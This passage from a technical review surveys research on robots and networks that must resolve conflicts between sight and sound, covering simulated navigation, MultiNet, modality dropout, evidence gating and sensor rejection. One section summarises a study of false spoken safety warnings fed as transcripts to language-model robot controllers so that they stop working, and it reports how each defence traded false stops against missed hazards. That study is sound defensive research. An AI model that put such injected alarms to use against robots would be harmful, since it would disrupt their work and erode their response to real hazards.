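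Again, the researchers changed only the sound. The other people in the house were there in both conditions, so the drop to 6.5% doesn't measure their effect, even though they resemble the silent dog in the street because the robot could see them but they didn't speak.

### The silent refrigerator

The robots in Ju, Huang and colleagues (2026), *From Instruction to Event*, have to work out what to do from a sound, without being given a request. When a robot hears a phone ringing, it has to move the phone somewhere else, and when it hears running water, it has to turn off the tap. The simulated rooms also contain silent objects of the same kinds, so a robot that only looks for a phone may find the wrong one.

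Ju and colleagues tested the robot with one of its inputs removed. Without sound or any other clue to the target's position, the robot never reached the target. With sound, it reached the target in 81.0% of trials. When the target was an object to pick up, the robot chose the right sequence of actions with 52.3% accuracy from an image alone, 98.3% from sound alone, and 99.0% from both. The robot therefore needs sound, but these tests didn't measure what it does when the image is misleading.

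When two objects sounded at once, adding the image slightly reduced the share of episodes the planner got right, from 69.5% with sound alone to 68.3%. The drop was larger in a second set of simulations, reported in *MuSTMM* by an overlapping team (Ju, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from 75.4% to 71.7%. Wang, Tran and Feiszli's video networks also did worse with an extra input.

In both sets of simulations, an object falls silent once the robot has dealt with it, so after the first object the robot has only one sound left to follow. In *MuSTMM*, the robot reached the first of two sounding objects in 49.2% of episodes. When it then dealt with that object successfully, it reached the second 84.4% of the time. The silence probably helped, but those episodes were probably easier too. The earlier simulations also showed the reverse, with 69.3% for the first object and 39.2% for the second, so removing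 a competing sound doesn't guarantee that the second object is easier to reach.

*MuSTMM* covers 31 houses and tests the robot in eight that it never encountered in training. The robot's navigation system builds a map from depth images and combines it with a memory of past sounds. When only one object made a sound, the robot reached its target in 75.3% of trials if the target was something to pick up, and in 68.3% if it was an appliance, door or tap.

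Ju and colleagues illustrate two of the failures. In one, a refrigerator was sounding its alarm, but the robot stopped at a different, silent refrigerator. This is a true conflict between sight and sound, and the closest any of these simulations comes to the dog in the street.

But this is a single example, with no figure for how often it happens. Look-alikes might explain most of the failed trips or hardly any. The robot usually reached the right object even with silent ones around, so it can't have been relying on appearance alone. Measuring the effect of the second refrigerator would require running the same episodes with and without it.

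In the other illustrated failure, echoes sent the robot towards a wall. Feedback eventually helped it correct its course and head for the target, but the correction took so long that it ran out of steps before it got there.

### False spoken alarms

Some robots now use a language model to choose their actions, and pass it a transcript of whatever the microphone picks up. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied whether someone could stop such a robot by speaking a false safety warning near it. They tested four models that accept text and images. Each model received a task, a computer-generated picture of a household scene, and a transcript that included a false warning, and chose the robot's next action.

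The models stopped the robot in roughly 2% to 14% of trials, averaged over all the alarms and defences, with the rate depending on the model and on how the system passed speech to it. Under the worst conditions, they stopped it in nearly every trial. A robot should stop when someone nearby warns of danger, so the models weren't malfunctioning in any ordinary sense.

Steinberg and Gal also tried seven versions of the instructions given to the models, including an undefended baseline that trusted the audio and one that told the model to check whether the picture supported what it had heard. Every version that reduced the effect of false alarms also made the models less likely to respond to real hazards, and with the strictest version they did not respond to real hazards at all.

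The camera image did help the models dismiss some false alarms. They rarely stopped when a warning described something that should have been in view, apparently because they could compare the claim with the scene. They couldn't use the image to rule out a claim about something outside the camera's view.

Defences also changed the kind of disruption. A model that no longer stopped the robot might keep acknowledging the warning or call a person for help, and the task still didn't get done. Steinberg and Gal count these responses as disruption too. Some models behaved this way even without a false alarm, so the disruption figures should be compared with those from trials that had none. In those trials, Qwen3-VL disrupted the task 10% to 60% of the time, depending on its instructions, and InternVL less than 4%.

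Here a picture conflicts with the meaning of written text rather than speech. The models received no audio, so they had no information about a voice's direction or tone. A real robot with two microphones might at least detect that a warning came from an empty corner, though a person calling from the next room could sound much the same.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the fix has to come from the design of the whole system, not from better instructions. They think speech from unknown people shouldn't go straight to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

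### What a camera check costs

Hearing is useful to a robot largely because it picks up events outside the camera's view. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an elderly person falling in another room. A robot that ignored every sound its camera couldn't confirm would miss that fall.

How much a clear picture should count depends on whether the hazard would have been visible. Suppose a robot's developers estimate that a spoken alarm has a 5% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a real hazard of that kind would show up on camera with probability $q$, and the camera shows nothing, the odds become

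$$\frac{1}{19}\times(1-q)$$

If the camera would show a hazard 95% of the time, the odds fall to 1 to 380. If the hazard is in the next room, the camera can't show it, so $q$ is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 19.

Suppose also that ignoring a real hazard is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The robot should then stop whenever the odds of a real hazard are better than 1 to 100. It should carry on in the first case and stop in the second, although the picture is equally clear in both. If ignoring a real hazard were 1,000 times as bad, the robot should stop in both cases.

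So a robot can't simply reject every warning its camera doesn't confirm. It has to work out whether the camera would show the hazard if it were real, based on where the hazard is supposed to be and whether anything blocks the view. It also has to accept some false alarms about hazards it can't see, because ignoring all such warnings would mean ignoring the real ones too.

Going to look is often the best response, since it brings the hazard into view. But the robot has to stop work to do so, and anyone who wants to waste its time can send it off again. If a real hazard is getting worse, the trip also takes time the robot could have spent calling for help.

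### Trials on physical robots

Few researchers have tested conflicts between sight and sound on physical robots. The table shows what each test described above changed and whether it used a physical robot.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Conflict between sight and sound? | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four figures at a table | The voice came from one figure and the movement from another | Yes, in place | Physical iCub, choosing one of four positions |
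| Misleading glance | A figure looked away from the speaker before the voice began | Partly: the glance misled, but nothing visible seemed to be speaking | Physical iCub head, moving its eyes once |
| Walking to a sounding object | A second object made a sound | No, competing sounds | Simulated |
| Fetching an object on request | A household noise played during the request | No, competing sounds | Simulated |
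| Planning or navigating with one input removed | The robot lost its sound or its image | No, a missing sense | Simulated |
| Silent refrigerator | A silent object of the right kind was present | Yes, in place, but with no failure rate | Simulated |
| False spoken alarms | A transcript described a hazard that wasn't there | In meaning, between text and picture | None, only decisions |

Both experiments with physical robots used animated figures on a screen, and the robot gave one response per trial. All the 2026 work was done in software, and Guo and colleagues leave the move to real robots for future work. Fan and colleagues' sound-swapping test measured only the movement the robot's network predicted, not whether the robot reached the right place.

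Simulation makes these experiments much easier to run. Zeng and colleagues' robots trained for up to 240 million steps, which would take almost two years of continuous movement at four steps a second. In a simulator, experimenters can also place a silent refrigerator wherever they want and always know which refrigerator is making the noise.

A real robot faces problems that these simulations mostly leave out. Its motors make noise close to its microphones, so turning towards a sound can make it harder to hear. Its estimate of its own position also drifts, whereas Guo and colleagues' simulator gave the robot its exact movements. If a real robot turns 20° but its software records 15°, the remembered direction of a sound will be off by 5° from then on.

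A useful trial would put a physical robot in a room with a sounding object and a silent one of the same kind, and let the robot keep moving. The researchers could record its first turn, where it finally stopped and how long it took, then repeat the trial without the silent object. The first turn would show how strongly the picture misled the robot, and the stopping place would show whether moving had corrected the mistake. Neither iCub experiment could measure that correction, because the robot could not listen a second time.

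## Training networks and robot policies to handle disagreement

The models described so far learned mainly from sights and sounds that agreed. A more direct approach is to train a network on signals that often disagree and reward it for deciding correctly whether to combine them.

### A network trained to combine or separate two signals

A passenger in a stationary train sometimes feels it start to move when the train on the next track pulls away. The view through the window suggests movement, but the balance organs in the inner ear detect none. Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, trained a small network called MultiNet on conflicts of this kind. MultiNet uses sight and balance rather than sight and sound, but it still has to work out whether one event produced both signals.

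Each example paired six frames of a moving photograph with a simplified vestibular signal, which is the signal from the balance organs. The researchers used 48,000 of these pairs to train MultiNet and another 16,000 to test it. The motion could be sideways, vertical, forwards or backwards, and rotational. For each of these four components, MultiNet had to estimate the average of the visual and vestibular speeds and the difference between them, and decide whether the same event had caused both signals. The average represents the passenger's own movement when the signals belong together, and the difference represents movement of the surroundings.

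A network for sight and sound could also output the average and the difference of the two directions. If a robot sees a dog at 0° and hears a bark from 30°, the average is 15° and the difference is 30°. The average alone would send the robot toward 15°, where there is nothing. But adding half the difference to the average gives 30°, so a network that keeps both numbers can still find the bark.

MultiNet's estimates of the average and the difference had correlations above 0.95 with the true values. Its decisions about whether there was a common cause were correct about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

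That 85% probably measures how well MultiNet judged whether two speeds were close, not whether they had a common cause. The speeds ranged from −4 to 4 pixels per frame, and the researchers labelled a pair "same event" if the gap between its speeds was smaller than the median gap, about 2.3. Two speeds drawn independently from that range have a median gap of 2.34, so the researchers probably drew them independently, in which case none of the pairs really had a common cause. They also used the same cut-off however blurred the vestibular signal was, whereas the cut-off in the causal inference formula grows when a sense is noisier.

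MultiNet learned to take noise into account when estimating motion, even though its training target was a plain average that gave no extra weight to the clearer signal. When Rideaux and colleagues made the visual motion less coherent, the network's estimates shifted towards the vestibular signal, as people's and monkeys' estimates do.

### Congruent and opposite units

MultiNet's two streams of input, sight and balance, meet in a layer of 64 units. After training, some of these units, called congruent units, responded most when sight and balance indicated motion in the same direction. Others, called opposite units, responded most when the two indicated opposite directions. Both kinds emerged early in training without anyone designing them. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells of both kinds, in roughly equal numbers, in a part of the macaque brain that processes motion.

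When the two signals are similar, the congruent units are more active, and their connections shift the network's decision towards "same event". When the signals differ, the opposite units are more active and shift it towards "different events". The decision is a number between 0 and 1. The researchers treated anything above 0.5 as a yes, but note that a network could also use the number as a weight, as Körding and colleagues' model does when it averages its two estimates.

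To see what each kind of unit contributed, Rideaux and colleagues silenced one kind and read the motion estimates from the other. With only congruent units, the estimates of the passenger's own motion held up well, but those of the surroundings' motion were much too small, though they still rose and fell correctly. With only opposite units, the estimates of the surroundings' motion held up well, and the network still tracked the passenger's own motion but greatly underestimated it. Either kind alone can therefore partly estimate both motions. This test covered only the motion estimates. The evidence that the balance between the two kinds determines the common-cause decision comes from the units' activity and the strengths of their connections.

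Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary congruent and opposite neurons achieve concurrent multisensory integration and segregation*, explain why a brain would need opposite units. If two equally reliable cues point 10° to the left and 10° to the right, the fused direction is straight ahead. The same is true if they point 40° to the left and 40° to the right, so a system that keeps only the fused direction cannot recover where either cue pointed.

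Their model represents each cue as an arrow that points in the estimated direction, with a length $\kappa$ that reflects its reliability. For cues with directions $x_1$ and $x_2$, the congruent units compute the sum of the arrows and the opposite units compute the difference:

$$\text{sum} = \kappa_1 e^{ix_1} + \kappa_2 e^{ix_2}, \qquad \text{difference} = \kappa_1 e^{ix_1} - \kappa_2 e^{ix_2}$$

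Adding these two results gives twice the first arrow, and subtracting them gives twice the second, so together they preserve both cues. Comparing the lengths of the two results also shows how well the cues agree. For two arrows of length 1 that are 30° apart, the sum has a length of 1.93 and the difference has a length of 0.52. At 150° apart, the sum has a length of 0.52 and the difference 1.93.

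A robot could not simply check which result is longer, because the sum is longer whenever the gap is under 90°, however reliable the cues are. That rule would attribute a bark to a silent dog 30° away. The robot would need a stricter threshold, which would have to be set or learned. Zhang and colleagues designed the connections between their units instead of training them. Their model assumes that the two directions tend to be similar and has no separate hypothesis of two sources, so it does not calculate the probability of a common cause.

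### Evidence from monkeys

Recordings from monkeys give some support to the idea that such cells detect conflict. In *A neural mechanism for detecting object motion during self-motion*, Kim, Angelaki and colleagues (2022) moved two macaques on a platform while the animals looked at two objects on a screen. One object was stationary in the simulated scene and the other was moving. Both slid across the monkey's view as the platform moved, so the monkey could not identify the moving object just by picking the one whose image moved.

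The useful clue was a conflict between two estimates of an object's distance, one from its movement across the view and the other from the difference between the images in the two eyes. The estimates agree for a stationary object but usually disagreed for the moving one. The monkeys chose correctly more often as the conflict grew, and they were near chance when the researchers removed the difference between the two images.

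Kim and colleagues recorded from 123 neurons. Those with mismatched preferences, such as for near objects by one clue and far objects by the other, tended to respond more strongly to the moving object. How well a neuron's two preferences matched had a moderate negative rank correlation (−0.39) with how strongly it favoured moving objects. The activity of neurons that consistently favoured moving objects also helped predict which object the monkey would choose.

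This is evidence that a brain can use mismatched cells to detect a conflict, but both clues were visual. For sight and balance, Rideaux and colleagues note that earlier recordings linked monkeys' choices to congruent cells but not to opposite ones. This counts less against a role for opposite cells than it seems to, because the monkeys had to combine the signals in those tasks, and congruent cells do the combining in both models.

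### Recalibrating one sense against another

The network that Tong and colleagues built for sight and sound is divided in a similar way. Its middle layer contains units that receive only sound, units that receive only sight, and units that receive both. The units that receive both are most active when the two sources are close together. An output layer then reconstructs each input from all of these units, so its output shifts towards the fused position or the separate one depending on which group is more active.

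In one simulation, the standard deviations were 8.1° for hearing and 1.7° for sight, close to those of the robot in the earlier worked example. With a prior of 0.5, the network's answers for the sound were typically within about a quarter of a degree of the exact calculation's average answers. With a prior of 0.95, the typical difference was about half a degree. The designers calculated the connections from formulas, so these results show that a network of this shape can do causal inference but don't show whether training would produce one.

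The network can also recalibrate its hearing. If people repeatedly see flashes to one side of the sounds that accompany them, they later hear sounds on their own as shifted to that side. This aftereffect can follow a single exposure, and it fades within tens of seconds. To reproduce it, the network adjusts a weight $\alpha$ on each input unit after every stimulus:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \eta\,\theta\,(\rho - \theta)$$

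Here $\theta$ is the unit's activity and $\rho$ is the activity that the output layer reconstructs for it, both as fractions of the maximum. The parameter $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If sight has shifted the reconstructed position to the right, the rule strengthens the units that fit the new position and weakens the ones that don't. When nothing is happening, the weights drift back to 1.

A robot could use this rule to gradually correct its hearing if someone knocked its microphones out of line, because the sight and sound of each event would disagree by the same few degrees. A bark 30° from a silent dog should barely change the robot's hearing, because the network would treat the two as separate and the reconstructed sound would stay near the original, leaving almost nothing to correct. But the rule doesn't identify which sensor moved, so if someone knocked the camera instead, the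 robot would shift its accurate hearing to match the misaligned camera.

### What these small networks leave out

All of these networks are small and work with very simple signals. MultiNet's vestibular input is a set of smooth bumps, each described by 32 numbers, and Tong and colleagues' network receives a sound's position but not the sound itself. Neither network could use the fact that a bark goes with a dog rather than a cat. Rideaux and colleagues suggest testing their approach on sight and sound.

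MultiNet also needed a "same event" label for every pair. Ordinary videos lack these labels, but an experimenter can create them. MMA-Bench swapped soundtracks deliberately, and Jia and colleagues chose where to place each simulated stereo sound, so both studies could label each pair. A developer could use such data to train a larger network to make MultiNet's decision with real barks and pictures.

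### Robot policies with stale or contradictory cameras

Most work on robot policies deals with conflicts between cameras, not between a camera and a microphone. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six policies that control a simulated robot arm using two cameras, one watching the scene from outside and one mounted on the arm's wrist. All six had learned from standard demonstrations. The researchers altered the images while the arm was working, in about 196,000 episodes covering 40 tasks.

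One set of tests made one camera's pictures stale by delaying them, freezing them or replaying old ones, while the other camera stayed up to date. A stale picture is clear, but it shows where things used to be, so it disagrees with the other camera's picture. Another set of tests removed one camera's view altogether. The table shows the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded 97.2% of the time with normal pictures.

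| | Outside camera altered | Wrist camera altered |
|---|---|---|
| Stale pictures | 21.4% | 19.7% |
| View removed | 43.3% | 2.2% |

A stale outside view harmed all three vision-language-action models more than having no outside view. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used several kinds of delay and several ways of removing a view, but it suggests that these policies would often have done better by ignoring the old images. However, π0.5 could do almost nothing without a wrist view, so discarding a stale one would have been a mistake.

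The researchers also edited one view to contradict the other while keeping both up to date. π0.5 succeeded 79.2% of the time when the views disagreed about how many objects there were, but only 52.5% of the time when they disagreed about where an object was. An extra object in one view may leave the target where it was, so the arm can succeed even if the policy does not detect the contradiction. The higher success rate therefore does not show that the policy identified which view was correct.

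Tests on a physical arm gave similar results, although each condition had only ten trials. When π0.5 had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, it succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, three when the target was hidden from the outside camera but visible to the wrist camera, and two when the outside camera's images were slightly delayed. In a shorter box-moving task, it never succeeded when the target was hidden, but the delay made no difference.

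### Removing a sense during training

The simplest remedy is modality dropout. For some training examples, the program picks one sense at random and replaces its input with zeros. The policy still has to produce the right movement, so it should learn to use the remaining input.

Random dropout takes no account of which sense the policy relies on. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, remove the dominant one instead. Their policy receives pictures from three cameras, a written instruction, and the electric currents in the arms' motors, which change when the robot touches something. Each training step works as follows:

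1. For each example, the program removes the sense that was dominant in the previous step, with a probability that rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends.
2. The policy predicts a movement, and the program adds up how much attention it paid to each sense.
3. The program updates the policy to improve the movement and to spread its attention more evenly.
4. The sense that received the most attention becomes the target for the next step.

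With $p_m$ for the share of attention that sense $m$ receives, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all of them are equal. The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.001, but it had a clear effect. The shares were already close to a third each before the program removed anything.

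The researchers tested the policy on a physical robot with two arms, giving it five attempts at each of six tasks, such as standing up a bottle and closing a zip. To simulate a failing connection, they blanked all three cameras with 10% probability each time the policy planned its next few movements.

| Training | Successes with normal vision | Successes with intermittent vision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
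| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to be chance. The results for individual tasks are much less certain. The robot trained with targeted dropout unplugged a cable more often with intermittent vision than with normal vision, which can only be chance. It also never closed the zip, while the ordinary robot closed it three times out of five. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision might make it harder to grasp small things precisely, but they have not shown this.

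The results don't show that targeting the dropout caused the difference, either. The policy trained with random dropout also lacked the entropy term, and by the end of training it gave 95% of its attention to vision. Training one policy with targeted dropout but no entropy term, and another with random dropout and the term, would separate the two effects.

Neither form of dropout trains the policy to handle a conflict, because a blank camera gives no wrong information. The entropy term could make conflicts worse in some cases, because it encourages the policy to spread its attention equally across the senses, whether or not each one is useful.

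### Teaching a policy which sensor matters

Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, account for how useful each sensor is. They describe two ways a policy can fail. It may rely on a sensor that is irrelevant at that moment, such as a wrist camera that shows only the floor while the robot is driving. Or it may stop working when a shelf blocks one camera, even though another still has the target in view.

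The method, evidence-gated regularisation, gives each sensor a score between 0 and 1 at every moment of the training data. A camera's score is based on how much of its picture the task's objects fill, compared with the camera with the best view. If a drink can fills 20% of the head camera's picture and 2% of the wrist camera's, their scores are 1 and 0.1. A touch sensor's score depends on whether the robot is touching what it should be.

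The program then checks how the policy responds when it covers parts of the pictures with random noise. With $v(o)$ standing for the policy's predicted movement given all its inputs $o$, the two penalties for sensor $m$ are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = w_{\text{inv}}\,\lVert v(o) - v(o_{\text{without } m})\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = w_{\text{suff}}\,\lVert v(o) - v(o_{\text{only } m})\rVert^2$$

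The first penalty applies if spoiling sensor $m$ changes the policy's movement, but only when the sensor's score $E$ is below 0.2. Its weight is $w_{\text{inv}} = (0.2 - E)/0.2$. The second applies if spoiling every sensor except $m$ changes the movement, but only when $E$ is above 0.5. Its weight is $w_{\text{suff}} = (E - 0.5)/0.5$. In the example, the wrist camera gets a weight of 0.5 on the first penalty, and the head camera gets a weight of 1 on the second. The policy therefore learns to ignore the wrist camera at that moment and act on the head camera alone. If no camera can see the task's objects, the program applies neither penalty.

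The researchers compared π0.5 with and without this training on 47 simulated skills. They also trained a version with random modality dropout. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task and inputs | Ordinary π0.5 | Random dropout | Evidence gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, all cameras intact | 12.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Handling objects, useless camera spoiled | 9.4 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
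| Driving, all cameras intact | 42.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| Driving, both wrist cameras spoiled | 15.5 | 15.5 | 37.3 |

Evidence gating removed most of the harm caused by corrupting a camera that wasn't useful in the first place. It helped less when only one useful camera was left, raising success at handling objects from 2.8% to 6.1%. Even the best policy failed in more than four out of five attempts to handle objects.

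Random dropout did badly both here and in Shikada and colleagues' study, reducing success even when every sensor was working. But both teams were promoting a rival method and may have put less effort into tuning dropout, so this is only moderate evidence against it.

Yang and colleagues tested a physical robot with two arms and three cameras by putting an unfamiliar object in view of a camera. The success rate rose from 30% with ordinary training to 85% with evidence gating, over 40 attempts each. On another arm, which had a camera and two touch sensors, the success rate rose from 55% to 70%, or three more successes in 20 attempts.

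This test comes closer to a sensory conflict than a blank or noisy picture does, because the camera had a clear view of a real object. But the object was only a distraction and didn't suggest a different answer to the robot's task, whereas a silent dog does when the robot is looking for the one that barked.

### Detecting and rejecting a bad sensor

Dropout and evidence gating change how a policy learns, but the finished policy uses all its inputs without checking them. An older approach checks the sensors while the robot is working. In *Detect, Reject, Correct*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a hole with a millimetre of clearance. The arm had a colour camera, a depth camera, a wrist force sensor, and information about its own position and speed.

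Their network merges these inputs into one embedding and then tries to reconstruct each input from it. It can easily reconstruct a picture like those in the training data, but not one with a black box over the arm. A large error therefore suggests that the sensor is faulty. If several sensors look faulty, the program rejects the one whose error is the most standard deviations above normal, then recalculates the embedding from the others.

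This works only if the control network can use an embedding made without one of the sensors. So at each training step, the program left out one sensor and penalised the distance between the resulting embedding and the complete one.

| Faulty sensor | Success if the faulty sensor is kept | Success if it is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| Depth camera | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| Force sensor | 81.3% | 78.0% |

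With every sensor working, the arm succeeded 96.7% of the time. When a camera was faulty, rejecting it recovered most of the drop in success rate, but rejecting a faulty force sensor made little difference. Without the penalty on the distance, the arm succeeded 99.3% of the time with normal inputs but only 0.7% of the time after rejecting a faulty colour camera.

A clear picture of a silent dog would probably pass this check because it looks like any other picture of a dog. The network also learned to tell whether its inputs came from the same moment or from different moments when the arm's positions were at least 6 centimetres apart. Lee and colleagues used this training only to improve the embedding, but a robot could use a similar output as a warning that its inputs disagree. The warning would not show which input to reject, if either.

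### Adapting a network while it is in use

Test-time adaptation changes the network's weights after deployment. The new data has no labels, so many methods adjust the weights to make the network's predictions more confident. If rain has made the predictions less confident, small changes that raise confidence often improve accuracy too.

Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, tested this on networks that recognise events in video clips. They corrupted the picture and sound together, for example with rain that streaks the picture and drums over the sound. In the most severe conditions, the accuracy of CAV-MAE, one of the better networks, fell from 65.5% to 35.5% on VGGSound's clips. Most existing adaptation methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. One of them, READ, adjusts how the network combines sight and sound. It worked well when only one sense was corrupted,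 but when both were, it did poorly and came to favour one sense over the other. Maharana and colleagues got better results on the same clips by giving less weight to the examples for which the network's predictions were least certain.

Later work has studied networks that must adapt to one problem after another without being reset. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (2026) reports that its method did better than earlier ones when either the picture or the sound was corrupted.

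Methods that reward certainty could backfire when both senses are clear. In an earlier example, a robot that saw a car and heard a bark added its scores and answered "car" with 92% confidence. Such a method would push its confidence towards 100%, and the bark would count for even less next time.

Using one sense to correct the other has a similar drawback. *Exploring Audio Cues for Enhanced Test-Time Video Model Adaptation* (2025) describes a video network that misclassified a blurred figure as someone playing the violin. A separate audio network detected speech and applause, a language model matched these to one of the video network's categories, and the video network learned to output "man speaking". This method improved accuracy by about 15% on one collection of corrupted clips and 8% on another. But if the video had clearly shown a violinist and the speech had come from a radio, the same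 method would have trained the network to label the violinist "man speaking".

### Which remedies deal with a conflict

The table compares the remedies by the problem researchers used them to solve. One remedy is training on swapped soundtracks, which improved Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on MMA-Bench.

| Remedy | Problem it addressed | Robot in the tests | Sound in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNet | Two clear signals that differ | None | No |
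| Tong and colleagues' network | Sight and sound in different places | None | Simulated positions only |
| Training on swapped soundtracks | Sight and sound with different meanings | None | Yes |
| Targeted dropout | A missing sense | Physical | No |
| Evidence gating | A spoiled or irrelevant sensor | Simulated and physical | No |
| Sensor rejection | A spoiled sensor | Simulated | No |
| Test-time adaptation | One or both senses corrupted | None | Yes |

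The first three deal with clear signals that contradict each other, and researchers didn't test any of them on a robot. The three that researchers did test on robots used cameras, touch, force or motor currents, and no microphones. Parisi and colleagues' iCub comes closest to combining the two, but it learned to copy people's choices, including their mistakes.

Evidence gating looks the easiest to extend to sound. A simulator always has a record of which object is making a noise, so it could give the microphones a high score while the target is sounding and the camera a low score when the target is out of view. The way the program spoils pictures would need a bigger change. Yang and colleagues used patches of random noise, but their method allows other choices. A program could instead insert a clear picture of a silent dog and penalise the robot if the picture changed its turn towards the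 hidden dog.

That penalty suits a robot that has to turn towards the bark. A robot that has to report whether sight and sound match would need the opposite training, because its answer should change when a different dog is put in the picture.
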